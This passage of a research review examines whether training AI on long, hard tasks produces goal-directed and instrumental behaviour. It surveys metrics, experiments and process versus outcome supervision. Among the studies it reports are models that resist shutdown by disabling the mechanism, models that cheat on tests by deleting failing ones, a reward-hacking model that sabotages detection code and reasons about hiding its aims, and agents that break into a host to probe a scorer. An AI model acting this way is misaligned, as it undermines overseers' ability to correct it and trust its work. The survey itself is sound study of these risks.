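Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who broadly agrees with Soares, replied that a system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but would still want things. He said that whether the wants of powerful systems will remain visible and controllable was a separate question to argue about next. This is a fair defence of what Soares literally claimed, but it leaves out most of what a pessimist would hope to show from the difficulty of the task, because the danger depends on that separate question. When Kokotajlo and the critics discussed it, they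 talked about training, and agreed that the wants of a system whose power came mostly from a lot of reinforcement learning might not stay so easy to see and change.

Another argument for Soares's view is that working out how to cure cancer is itself a long and difficult task, even if the only output is text. The planner has to choose which sub-problems to attack, notice dead ends and return to the main line, so one might expect it to have goals of its own, and "answer the question" might not be the main one. The first half of this argument is plausible. But a system can steer its reasoning towards an answer without having a goal about what the laboratory does with it. Concluding that it has such a goal again requires assuming that steering learned in one setting spreads to others.

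### The stadium builder

The online essay *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025) makes a similar complaint in terms of probability. It describes the mistake of replacing what you know with a weaker fact that follows from it, then reasoning as though the weaker fact were all you had. Suppose you want to guess how many children someone has. The answer is a non-negative 32-bit integer, meaning a whole number between zero and a few billion. Almost all such numbers are greater than a million, so if you used only that fact and ignored that you were counting children, you would conclude that the person probably has more than a million.

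In symbols, you want $P(A \mid X)$, notice that $X$ implies $Y$, and work out $P(A \mid Y)$ instead. Sometimes this does no harm. If Bob is a doctor, he can prescribe medicines, so he can probably prescribe Ozempic. But the same inference fails if Bob is a vet.

The critic applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums without supervision ($X$). Such an AI would deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning permission and refuse to spend the money on a magnificent statue out front, so it shows plenty of goal-directed behaviour ($Y$). Goal-directed agents in general are said to eliminate whatever threatens them ($A$). But nothing in the picture of the builder at work suggests that it has to eliminate anybody. You reach that conclusion only if you think about goal-directed agents in general and forget the stadium builder.

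The critic acknowledges that this is a caricature of MIRI, and it omits part of MIRI's argument. Besides appealing to what goal-directed agents are like in general, MIRI proposes a mechanism: whatever gets an AI past obstacles will also get it past people who interfere. But a builder who waits for the planning committee, redraws the plans and applies again has also got past an obstacle while following the rules. MIRI's argument requires the AI's persistence to override the limits on how it may persist, and the length of the task doesn't establish that it will.

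The critic sees two ways to defend the conclusion. First, the builder might be under attack, legally or by hackers, in which case it may well need to defeat threats. Second, a sufficiently clever system that shows some signs of goal-directedness might develop the others through generalisation. The critic doubts this second defence, because it isn't clear what the extra agency would be needed to explain. A company might assemble the builder from an AI legal team, an AI construction team and so on, each with a record on smaller projects, or train it in a very accurate simulation of a city, where people could see how it behaved. In both cases, the training already accounts for all the goal-directed behaviour needed to build the stadium.

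One commenter replied that a stadium is too easy an example, because people already know how to build one and can tell whether it is any good. If the job were to eliminate all disease, nobody would know which teams to assemble, so the AIs would have to create new AIs as they went along, and no simulation would be good enough to train in. The critic answered that eliminating disease is a bigger job of the same kind. It would take exceptionally good science, negotiation, project management and office politics, but it still wouldn't involve getting rid of threatening people. The commenter has the stronger argument about building such a system, because the critic's reassurance relied on parts with a track record, and parts the system designed for itself would have none. It doesn't follow that the finished system would be hostile.

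A second commenter objected that training might produce a builder that wants stadiums regardless of the law, and threatens the mayor to get a permit. The commenter also described an AI that runs a stadium to maximise income and so is never finished. The critic replied that both examples propose what the AI wants, whereas the argument was supposed to start from what it does and derive what it wants. The critic is right, though developers might give an AI the second goal.

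The most careful response used the same probabilities. Every harmless stadium builder is also a harmless goal-directed system, and it follows that

$$P(X \mid Y) \le \frac{P(\text{not } A \mid Y)}{P(\text{not } A \mid X)}$$

Describing something only by its general category is badly misleading only when it is a rare kind within that category. For example, a caller who reports a tiger as "a feline" misleads the vet because most felines are house cats. Similarly, if only 1% of goal-directed systems are harmless but half of the systems that do long tasks are, then systems that do long tasks can make up at most 2% of goal-directed systems. But the commenter argued that systems that do long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems, not a rare exception.

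The inequality is valid only within a single population. According to the critic, the pessimistic figure comes from imagining agents with more or less arbitrary goals, while the stadium builder comes from imagining things people would find useful. Few agents with arbitrary goals would reliably do any particular useful job. Nobody has a well-founded distribution over future AI systems that would settle which population to use.

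Another complaint was that the example of the children is not a case of the fallacy, because it implicitly assumes that every number in the range is equally likely, which doesn't follow from the fact that you are counting children. That seems a reasonable criticism of the example, but the advice not to throw away information still holds.

### What an end makes necessary

Part of this dispute depends on the difference between what a task requires and what would merely help. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, draws on Aristotle's distinction between what is necessary without qualification and what is necessary *if* some end is to be achieved, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams or something like them, though nothing in their nature makes them form a house. On Fourie's structural reading, instrumental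 goals such as acquiring resources arise the same way. People impose an end on an AI through training and deployment, and given that end, a long enough horizon and a certain environment, some means become necessary even though no designer asked for them.

Fourie also offers a contingent reading, based on Aristotle's account of accident. A man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money, and the debtor repays him. Each had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, some training data, a user's request and a quirk of the computer system might combine to make an AI behave as though it wanted resources, even though its task did not require them.

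The structural reading is close to task-contingent agency, and it shows how much depends on the details of the task. Building a stadium with unreliable suppliers plausibly requires persistence, but it doesn't require getting rid of the planning committee, even if that would save some time. MIRI's list of things an AI would want includes both what a task requires and what would only help. Because power and resources *further* most goals, MIRI infers that a powerful system will pursue them. That inference requires a system that takes every advantage available, and a system can complete long tasks without doing so.

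Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of complex machines, not try to eliminate them like software bugs. Managing them is sensible, but hypothetical necessity doesn't really support giving up on eliminating them. If the means are necessary only given the end, you can get rid of them by not imposing the end, or by imposing a smaller one. Fourie suggests something like this when proposing shorter planning horizons to reduce the need for resources and self-preservation. The contingent reading gives even less reason to think the behaviour is unavoidable, since a different combination of training and circumstances might not have produced it, though it would be difficult to know in advance which combinations to avoid.

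### What would change each side's mind

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI would be unable to do until it wanted things, and worried that Soares would still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research ten times faster. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (This is Matthew Barnett, writing for the company Mechanize, not the Peter Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against a version of the argument whose defenders can dismiss any harmless system, after the fact, as not capable enough to count.

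In 2023 another of Soares's critics gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookshop. He expected that such an AI could still be a tool. Someone replied that he hadn't defined what makes a system tool-like or how to measure it, and that this was exactly what people disagreed about.

The stadium critic suggests a way to start measuring how broadly AI systems pursue their goals. Coding systems clearly try to write code that passes its checks, and sometimes cheat to do so. If they wanted passing code more broadly, they might also talk users into easier specifications, secretly weaken the specifications, argue against strict checks, or encourage people to order code they didn't need. The critic had used these systems a great deal and never seen any of this. One person's experience is weak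 evidence, but researchers could look for these behaviors systematically. They could also change a system's instructions halfway through a long job to see whether it drops the old goal.

Those who think that hard tasks bring dangerous goals should change their minds if AI takes on longer and less familiar work while dangerous behaviour stays rare and the systems remain easy to redirect. Barnett and Gillen have made their view easier to test by saying where their argument starts to apply. Suppose a system made novel science thirty times faster, with people doing a few per cent of the work, and people could still easily switch it from one project to another. That would count heavily against the view that such work brings goals people cannot easily change. But a system with hidden goals might behave the same way while it was being watched, so the test would need some way of looking inside the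 system.

Suppose developers trained several systems to the same level on the same long tasks, one by rewarding results, one by imitation and one by having people judge each step. If all of them held on to their goals and worked around their overseers to a similar degree, and if every attempt to train this out of them also made them worse at the tasks, it would be hard to keep blaming the rewards, and those who think that agency depends on the training method should change their minds.

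## What experiments show about training and goal pursuit

Nobody appears to have trained copies of the same network in several ways on the same long tasks and compared how the copies pursue goals.

The ideal experiment would train copies of the same network, varying only the training method, until they were equally skilled at a task. Researchers would then cancel the task or change the instructions and see which copies kept doing the original one. Repeating this with easier tasks and larger networks would show how much task difficulty and network size contribute to this persistence.

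Equal skill is hard to achieve when comparing copies of a model trained in different ways. If a copy trained by imitation can repair only half as many software projects as one rewarded for results, it may be docile only because it is less capable. If it needs ten times as much training to catch up, the copies then differ in the amount of training as well as the method.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

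The experiment also needs a measure of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that you can say a system has a goal when saying so helps you predict what it does. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and heads for it 80% of the time. If you knew nothing about mice, you would give each direction a 50% chance. You would predict the mouse's behaviour better by assuming that it wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and the measure is the size of that improvement.

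To calculate it, choose a utility function $U$, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Among all the ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, take the most random one, so that you assume nothing about the mouse except how well it pursues cheese. This gives a family of predictions $\pi_\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best move more and more reliably. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy $\pi$ is then

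$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $d_t$ is the decision at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation and $n_t$ is the number of options. For this mouse the best value of $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

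On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, an agent scores zero for anything it can't affect, which seems right. It also scores lower for reaching an easy goal than a hard one. When they enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policy's score for reaching the target fell, because more policies would have got there anyway. They also prove that if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Some evidence of goals that outlast a task should therefore appear early, which is useful to anyone looking for them. But this doesn't help to distinguish a long-term goal from a short-term one that requires the same first steps.

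The score depends heavily on which outcomes you consider. Any policy that never acts at random can get a perfect score for pursuing its own actions, which is Shah's point about the twitching robot. But if you leave out the outcome the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find evidence of goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a system lacks it.

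A system may also fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose co-authors include Rohin Shah, try to allow for this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average performance, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions would achieve, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve by fully using its abilities. Testing the model on each part of the task separately gives an estimate of $R_{\text{full}}$. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could measure the blocks any number of times, with some error each time. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger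 task than when it was the whole task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only a little.

This is close to what the ideal experiment needs, because it allows a comparison between copies of unequal skill. But Everitt and colleagues could not systematically test reasoning models, which usually receive a lot of reinforcement learning, because these models often made up the environment's responses to their own actions.

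### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is pursuing a goal or behaving well for some other reason, so other researchers examine the network itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with artificial worlds of ten states, in which they could generate policies by different methods. They chose some policies at random and computed others to be optimal for a randomly chosen reward. They defined the goal-directedness of a policy as

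$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{optimised for a reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random})}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that $\pi$ is one of the optimised policies, given equal numbers of each. They trained a classifier to estimate $p$. The policies it rated as goal-directed tended to keep moving and to keep many states within reach, which earlier theoretical work had linked to seeking power.

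Language models are too complicated for this, so Xu and Rivera used sparse scoring during training as a stand-in for goal-directedness, by analogy with rewards that come rarely and so require planning ahead. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics, scoring some copies on every token (a word or fragment of a word) and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to identify how a copy had been scored from its activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it runs. They then tried the classifier on models fine-tuned on different mathematics problems. It rated the models trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all of them.

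Sparse scoring has a detectable effect, but that effect may have nothing to do with goals. A model that learns to predict one token of a solution is still imitating, and it gets no reward for reaching the right answer. This measure would also make the ideal experiment circular, because it counts a system as goal-directed based on how it was trained.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated mazes. From its activations they decoded a rough map, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves it was about to make. Its actions were broadly consistent with the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. But when the researchers removed the door, the model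 still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who had watched only the mazes with doors would have thought that the model sought the key only to reach the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want cheese now or be willing to wait until tomorrow. The same behaviour usually fits many such goals, and the goal-directedness score depends on which one the researcher picks. The calculation also assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice race for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

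One objection to looking inside a network for its goals is that two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a classifier that recognises one may miss the other. Another is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that looks for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese at all. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to work out from the weights which task each network had learned, and it did no better than chance.

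That experiment is weak evidence against looking inside networks in general. The networks were tiny and the classifier used only their raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues decoded the goal's position from the activations of a much larger model as it ran. Their result shows that the model keeps track of where the goal is, but not that it pursues the goal. The argument about describing goals is much better. "Get the tests to pass this afternoon" and "keep the tests passing forever" predict the same behaviour all afternoon, even though the difference between them is what people worry about.

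Rajcic and Søgaard think measurement has some use. They say a score describes how well a particular model of agency fits a system, and that researchers should study how agents behave in realistic simulations. Researchers can still compare two systems using the same imperfect measure, as long as they don't treat the result as a fact about all the goals those systems might have.

### Claiming that a system has no goals

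It is hard to show that an AI has no goals. A low score on a test of goal pursuit might mean that the system has none, that the testers looked for the wrong outcomes, or that the system couldn't pursue its goals in the test. Watching it repair software for an afternoon without incident wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A defensible claim would be narrower. The developer could name the worrying goals, such as avoiding shutdown or continuing a cancelled job, and create situations in which a system with each goal would behave differently from one without it. She would also need to show that the system could pursue each goal, for example by asking it to. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to find out whether something in them stores and stabilises a goal. This would strengthen the claim, but the claim would still cover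 only the goals and situations she had thought to test.

Claims that a model has goals must meet the same standard. An experiment in which a model sometimes resists shutdown shows that the model can behave this way, but doesn't show that it wants to survive.

### Rewards, cheating and unintended goals

The agent that ran past its coin in CoinRun comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made agents much more likely to go after it. In another of the paper's games, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were later plentiful, the agents kept collecting them well beyond what they needed to open the chests.

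These results support the view that goals depend on training, since changing the training levels changed the goal while the reward stayed the same. But they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the unintended goal, because every agent was trained with it. Training a system to imitate a player who runs to the end of each level would have left the player's goal just as ambiguous.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its aims. When they asked it to work on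 code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. The comparison is well controlled because only the instructions changed, while the tasks and rewards stayed the same. It shows that reinforcement learning can spread bad behaviour well beyond the tasks it rewards, which favours the training-based argument. But the rewards alone did not determine what the model learned, and how the model interpreted its own cheating mattered a great deal. It remains unclear whether the model acquired a lasting goal or learned to act like the sort of character who cheats.

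In August 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR said the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. That is roughly what you would expect if training on scores leads systems to pursue scores, but nobody has tested differently trained agents in the same situation.

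### Tests of finished agents

Most recent experiments compare models that companies have already trained. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested nine models on 90 flawed computer-use tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. In another, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk too small to hold it. Some agents kept trying commands, and sometimes damaged the virtual machine so badly that it would no longer start.

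Shayegani and colleagues define *blind goal-directedness* as pursuing a request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible. On average, the models they tested showed it in 80.8% of tasks and completed the unwanted action in 41.3%. They developed the tasks through many pilot runs to produce this behaviour reliably, so 80.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the differences between models in any simple way. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, showed the behaviour in 84.4% of tasks, and GPT-5, which can, showed it in 85.5%. Models trained specifically to use computers showed it less often, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 63.3%. This is the opposite of what you would expect if more training as an agent always made models more relentless. But the models came from different companies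 and differed in size and safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one method.

Some of the behaviour is also hard to describe as strong goal pursuit. One user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder. Agents often guessed which of two scripts to run from their names, without reading either, then deleted all the files. An agent strongly pursuing a tidy folder would have read the scripts first. Everitt and colleagues would probably call this a lack of goal-directedness, much like building a tower without measuring the blocks properly. The attempts to create the impossible partition are better evidence of persistence, though the user had asked for the partition.

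In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would resist being switched off. They gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so they could carry on, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some cases a model did this up to 97% of the time.

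The problems were easy, so their difficulty can't explain the resistance. Someone who thinks that hard tasks produce goals could reply that the models had picked up the habit while training on harder problems. The researchers did not vary the training, so the result fits either view. They did vary the prompts, and the rate of resistance changed considerably depending on how clearly the instruction was worded and whether the prompt suggested self-preservation. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most authoritative instructions there. This makes it hard to tell how much of the resistance was attachment to the task and how much was confusion about which instruction took priority.

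*Instrumental Choices* (2026) keeps the models fixed and varies the tasks more systematically. It tests ten models on seven tasks, each with matched versions that differ in one respect. The biggest effects came from changing whether the task required the instrumental behaviour, whether the agent had permission for it, and how useful it was. This supports the view that the task matters, and it fits Fourie's distinction between what an end requires and what merely helps.

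But the rate of instrumental behaviour also depended on the model. Two Gemini models showed it in 57 of 336 runs (about 17%), while the other eight models showed it in 29 of 1,344 (about 2%). All ten faced the same tasks, so some difference between the models must explain the gap. It could be the training method, but it could equally be the training data or the companies' safety work. The low rate among the other eight is also evidence that a model able to do such tasks won't generally resort to instrumental behaviour, at least for tasks of this size.

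### Changing how a model learns

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines how training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. This happened both when the model imitated bad examples and when it learned through reinforcement learning, but imitation produced it in substantially fewer steps.

So narrow training can have broad bad effects without reinforcement learning. The difference in speed is less informative than it looks, because an example to copy gives the network a target for every word, while a reward is a single number for the whole attempt. The experiment also measured misaligned answers to questions, not persistence in pursuing an outcome, so it is better evidence about how bad behaviour spreads than about where goal-directedness comes from.

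*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compares three versions of the Qwen3 language model at each of two sizes, 4 billion and 30 billion weights. "Base" is only pretrained, "Instruct" is further trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" is further trained to reason at length. The paper tests them on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. Each prompt included an added short passage that either encouraged or forbade such behaviour, and another AI model judged the answers.

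| Model | Instrumental answers when encouraged | Instrumental answers when forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Changing the passage shifted the rate by 35 to 79 percentage points. Among models of the same size given the same passage, differences in training shifted it by at most 23 points. Christiano would expect this if a model's apparent goals come largely from its prompt. The base models also gave many instrumental answers without any training on rewards, presumably because human writing contains many characters who scheme to get what they want.

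Further training seems mostly to have made the models better at following instructions, both benign and harmful. But Hoscilowicz reports no results without either passage, so the experiment doesn't show how each model would behave by default. It is also much easier for a model to write that it would avoid shutdown than to persistently avoid it.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, come closest to tracking the effect of reinforcement learning itself. They used the same 76 scenarios to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model whose developers released snapshots from different points in its training. The developers first trained the model to imitate examples, then used direct preference optimisation to make it favour the better of two answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check,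 such as comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, determines the reward. This last stage is a fairly pure form of outcome-based training.

The model gave instrumental answers less often at the end of training than after imitation, contrary to a simple version of the training-based argument, in which such answers should increase as rewards accumulate. The rate rose from 25.0% of scenarios after imitation to 38.2% after the preference stage and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the final model. Compared with the imitation stage, the final model had stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started giving them in three. The rate also fell overall in a larger version of the model with 32 billion weights, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

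Alparslan and colleagues checked whether scenarios with sinister wording explained the decline, and found that it was unchanged after they removed the effect of the wording. They suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning the checker rewards, without creating any general pressure to seek power.

The decline is good evidence against a steady increase, at least for this model. The evidence for the peak is weaker, because when a second AI model judged the same answers, it agreed with the first only 55% of the time at step 200, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 88% for the final model. The answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, and models trained to reason often write more as training goes on. If the later snapshots hit the limit more often before reaching a decision, that could explain some of the decline.

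Another problem is that the final model went through imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning in sequence, so the study shows what each stage added to the previous ones, but not what each would do alone. The study also provides little evidence about long tasks. Someone who thinks that goals come from years of difficult research would not expect solving mathematics problems to produce many.

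The MONA experiments vary the training more deliberately by shortening the period over which an action earns credit. Other experiments do so by comparing rewards for steps with rewards for answers. OLMo's public snapshots would also allow a small version of the ideal experiment. Researchers could take two copies of the model from the end of the imitation stage. They could reward one for correct answers and train the other to imitate worked solutions to the same problems, until both solved equally many. Then they could assign both a long software repair, cancel it halfway through, and see which one stopped.

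## Scoring the steps instead of the result

Under process-based supervision, an overseer scores each step by whether it looks sound, and training uses those scores instead of rewarding the result. The overseer may be a person, a model trained to predict people's scores, or a person working with AI assistance. A step might be a line of a mathematical solution, a computer command, or a proposal to send an email.

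The two methods update the network differently. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ everything the system had seen by then. In a simple form of outcome-based training, the change to the weights $\theta$ is proportional to

$$R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes that action more likely, and $R$ is how much better or worse than usual the whole attempt turned out. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same push, including the useless and dishonest ones. Step scoring replaces $R$ with a separate score $s_t$ for each step:

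$$\sum_t s_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

In the software project, outcome scoring gave full marks to the attempt that deleted the failing tests. Suppose instead that an engineer reads and scores each proposed command before it runs. She gives the deletion a bad mark. In the attempt that stopped when a library would not install, she gives the first command a good mark, because trying to install the library was reasonable, and the decision to stop a bad one.

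That bad mark teaches the network to persist. The engineer wants a working program, so she approves of looking up the error and trying again, and the network learns to do what she approves of. If step scoring produced a system that could repair unfamiliar projects, that system would still meet Soares's criterion for wanting a working program. People who think a system able to do hard tasks will have goals would expect this. But step scoring might leave out the kinds of persistence the engineer would reject if she read about them, such as deleting tests or working around her.

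### Two aims under one name

Most research on "process supervision" scores steps to get more right answers. Some AI safety researchers instead want to make sure that real-world results never reinforce anything the system does. Only their proposal bears on whether training produces agency, but most of the numbers come from the research on accuracy.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes process-based supervision, a safety proposal, as he understood it from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The system thinks in a sealed environment, where it can't communicate with anything outside, and then proposes a step. Usually a person or a simple program carries out the step. Occasionally the process pauses and an auditor, without trying the step, judges how reasonable it looks. The auditor's score adjusts only the thinking the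 system has done since its previous proposal, so the training signal never covers a period in which the system's actions affected the world.

Suppose the repair system gets into a locked server by emailing a supplier and pretending to be the company's director. Outcome-based training strengthens the pretence if it helps to finish the job, even if nobody notices it. Over many projects, the system may become bolder and better at this. Under the rule Byrnes describes, training strengthens the pretence only if an auditor reads the proposed email and likes it. The training-based argument relies partly on updates strengthening whatever led to a good result, and this rule removes that part.

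The rule also stops later scores from counting towards earlier steps. If Monday's proposal earned credit from Tuesday's audit, the system could gain by doing something on Monday to make the auditor more lenient. MONA, a training method that combines approval with a short horizon, follows the same rule.

### What the mathematics experiments found

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision at DeepMind, using grade-school word problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers trained a scorer on the resulting 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The model then wrote 96 candidates for each step, the scorer picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the solutions built this way.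 For comparison, the researchers trained another scorer using only whether final answers were right.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

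In each case, a scorer also helped to choose among 96 finished solutions at test time. Rewarding only final answers produced many more right answers that rested on a mistake. But the scorer that had learned from final answers did as well as the one that had learned from people's judgements of steps. (The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% means nothing, because the second figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1% depending on whether one rater or both had to find the mistake.)

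Uesato and colleagues found that the scorer trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In school arithmetic, a sound step and a step that leads to the right answer are nearly always the same thing. In software repair, an unsound step can still produce a result that is scored as correct, as the deleted tests show.

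*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder mathematics, a stronger model and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and scores the solution as $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$. Ten steps at 0.99 give a score of about 0.90, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to about 0.27.

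Choosing among many solutions with this scorer gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and notes that the labels took significant labour to produce. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with identical solutions, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

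However, Lightman and colleagues never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, and judged it by how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. The best-known result in favour of process supervision is therefore not direct evidence of how rewarding steps affects a system's goals.

### How results get back into the scores

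Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that do this by Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating something from repeated random trials. In a simple version, the model starts from a given step and finishes the problem $K$ times, and the step's score is

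$$\hat s_t=\frac{\text{number of completions that reach the right answer}}{K}$$

A high score means only that success tends to follow the step. Nobody has judged whether the step is sound. Uesato and colleagues likewise note that when a scorer is trained on final answers, a policy that maximises the scorer's output at every step is maximising the estimated chance of a correct final answer.

If the repair system used this method with passing tests as the measure of success, deleting all the failing tests would get a perfect score, because every completion from that point would pass. This is outcome-based training with the reward spread across the steps, but people would still call the scorer a process reward model, the usual name for a model that scores steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that researchers can train one without collecting any data under process supervision.

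Results can also affect step scores through human labels. DeepMind's annotators counted a step as a major mistake if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The researchers also had so few labels that they initialized their step scorer with the weights of the one trained on final answers. And an engineer who has seen twenty approved fixes fail will mark down the next one. This last influence seems tolerable, because the results reach the system slowly, after the engineer has made sense of them, and they won't reinforce a trick that she would reject on reading it.

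The problem is worse for agents, because it's often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that process reward models for agents have to estimate each action's correctness from eventual outcomes, and that a learned step scorer can be gamed much as a learned scorer of final answers can. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared specification of its inputs and outputs. Such a program is harder to game than a learned judge, but it can't check whether an email is honest.

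DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried process reward models and gave them up. In its 2025 paper on R1, the company explained that intermediate steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness, and that a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking and takes extra resources to retrain. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for choosing among finished answers, but thought the benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It was judging step scores as a way to get right answers, so its findings provide little evidence about whether they would be worth the extra computation as a safety measure.

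Some newer work on agents keeps step scores but gives the result the final say. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, start with a common method called GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit $A$, positive or negative. They multiply this by a weight for each action:

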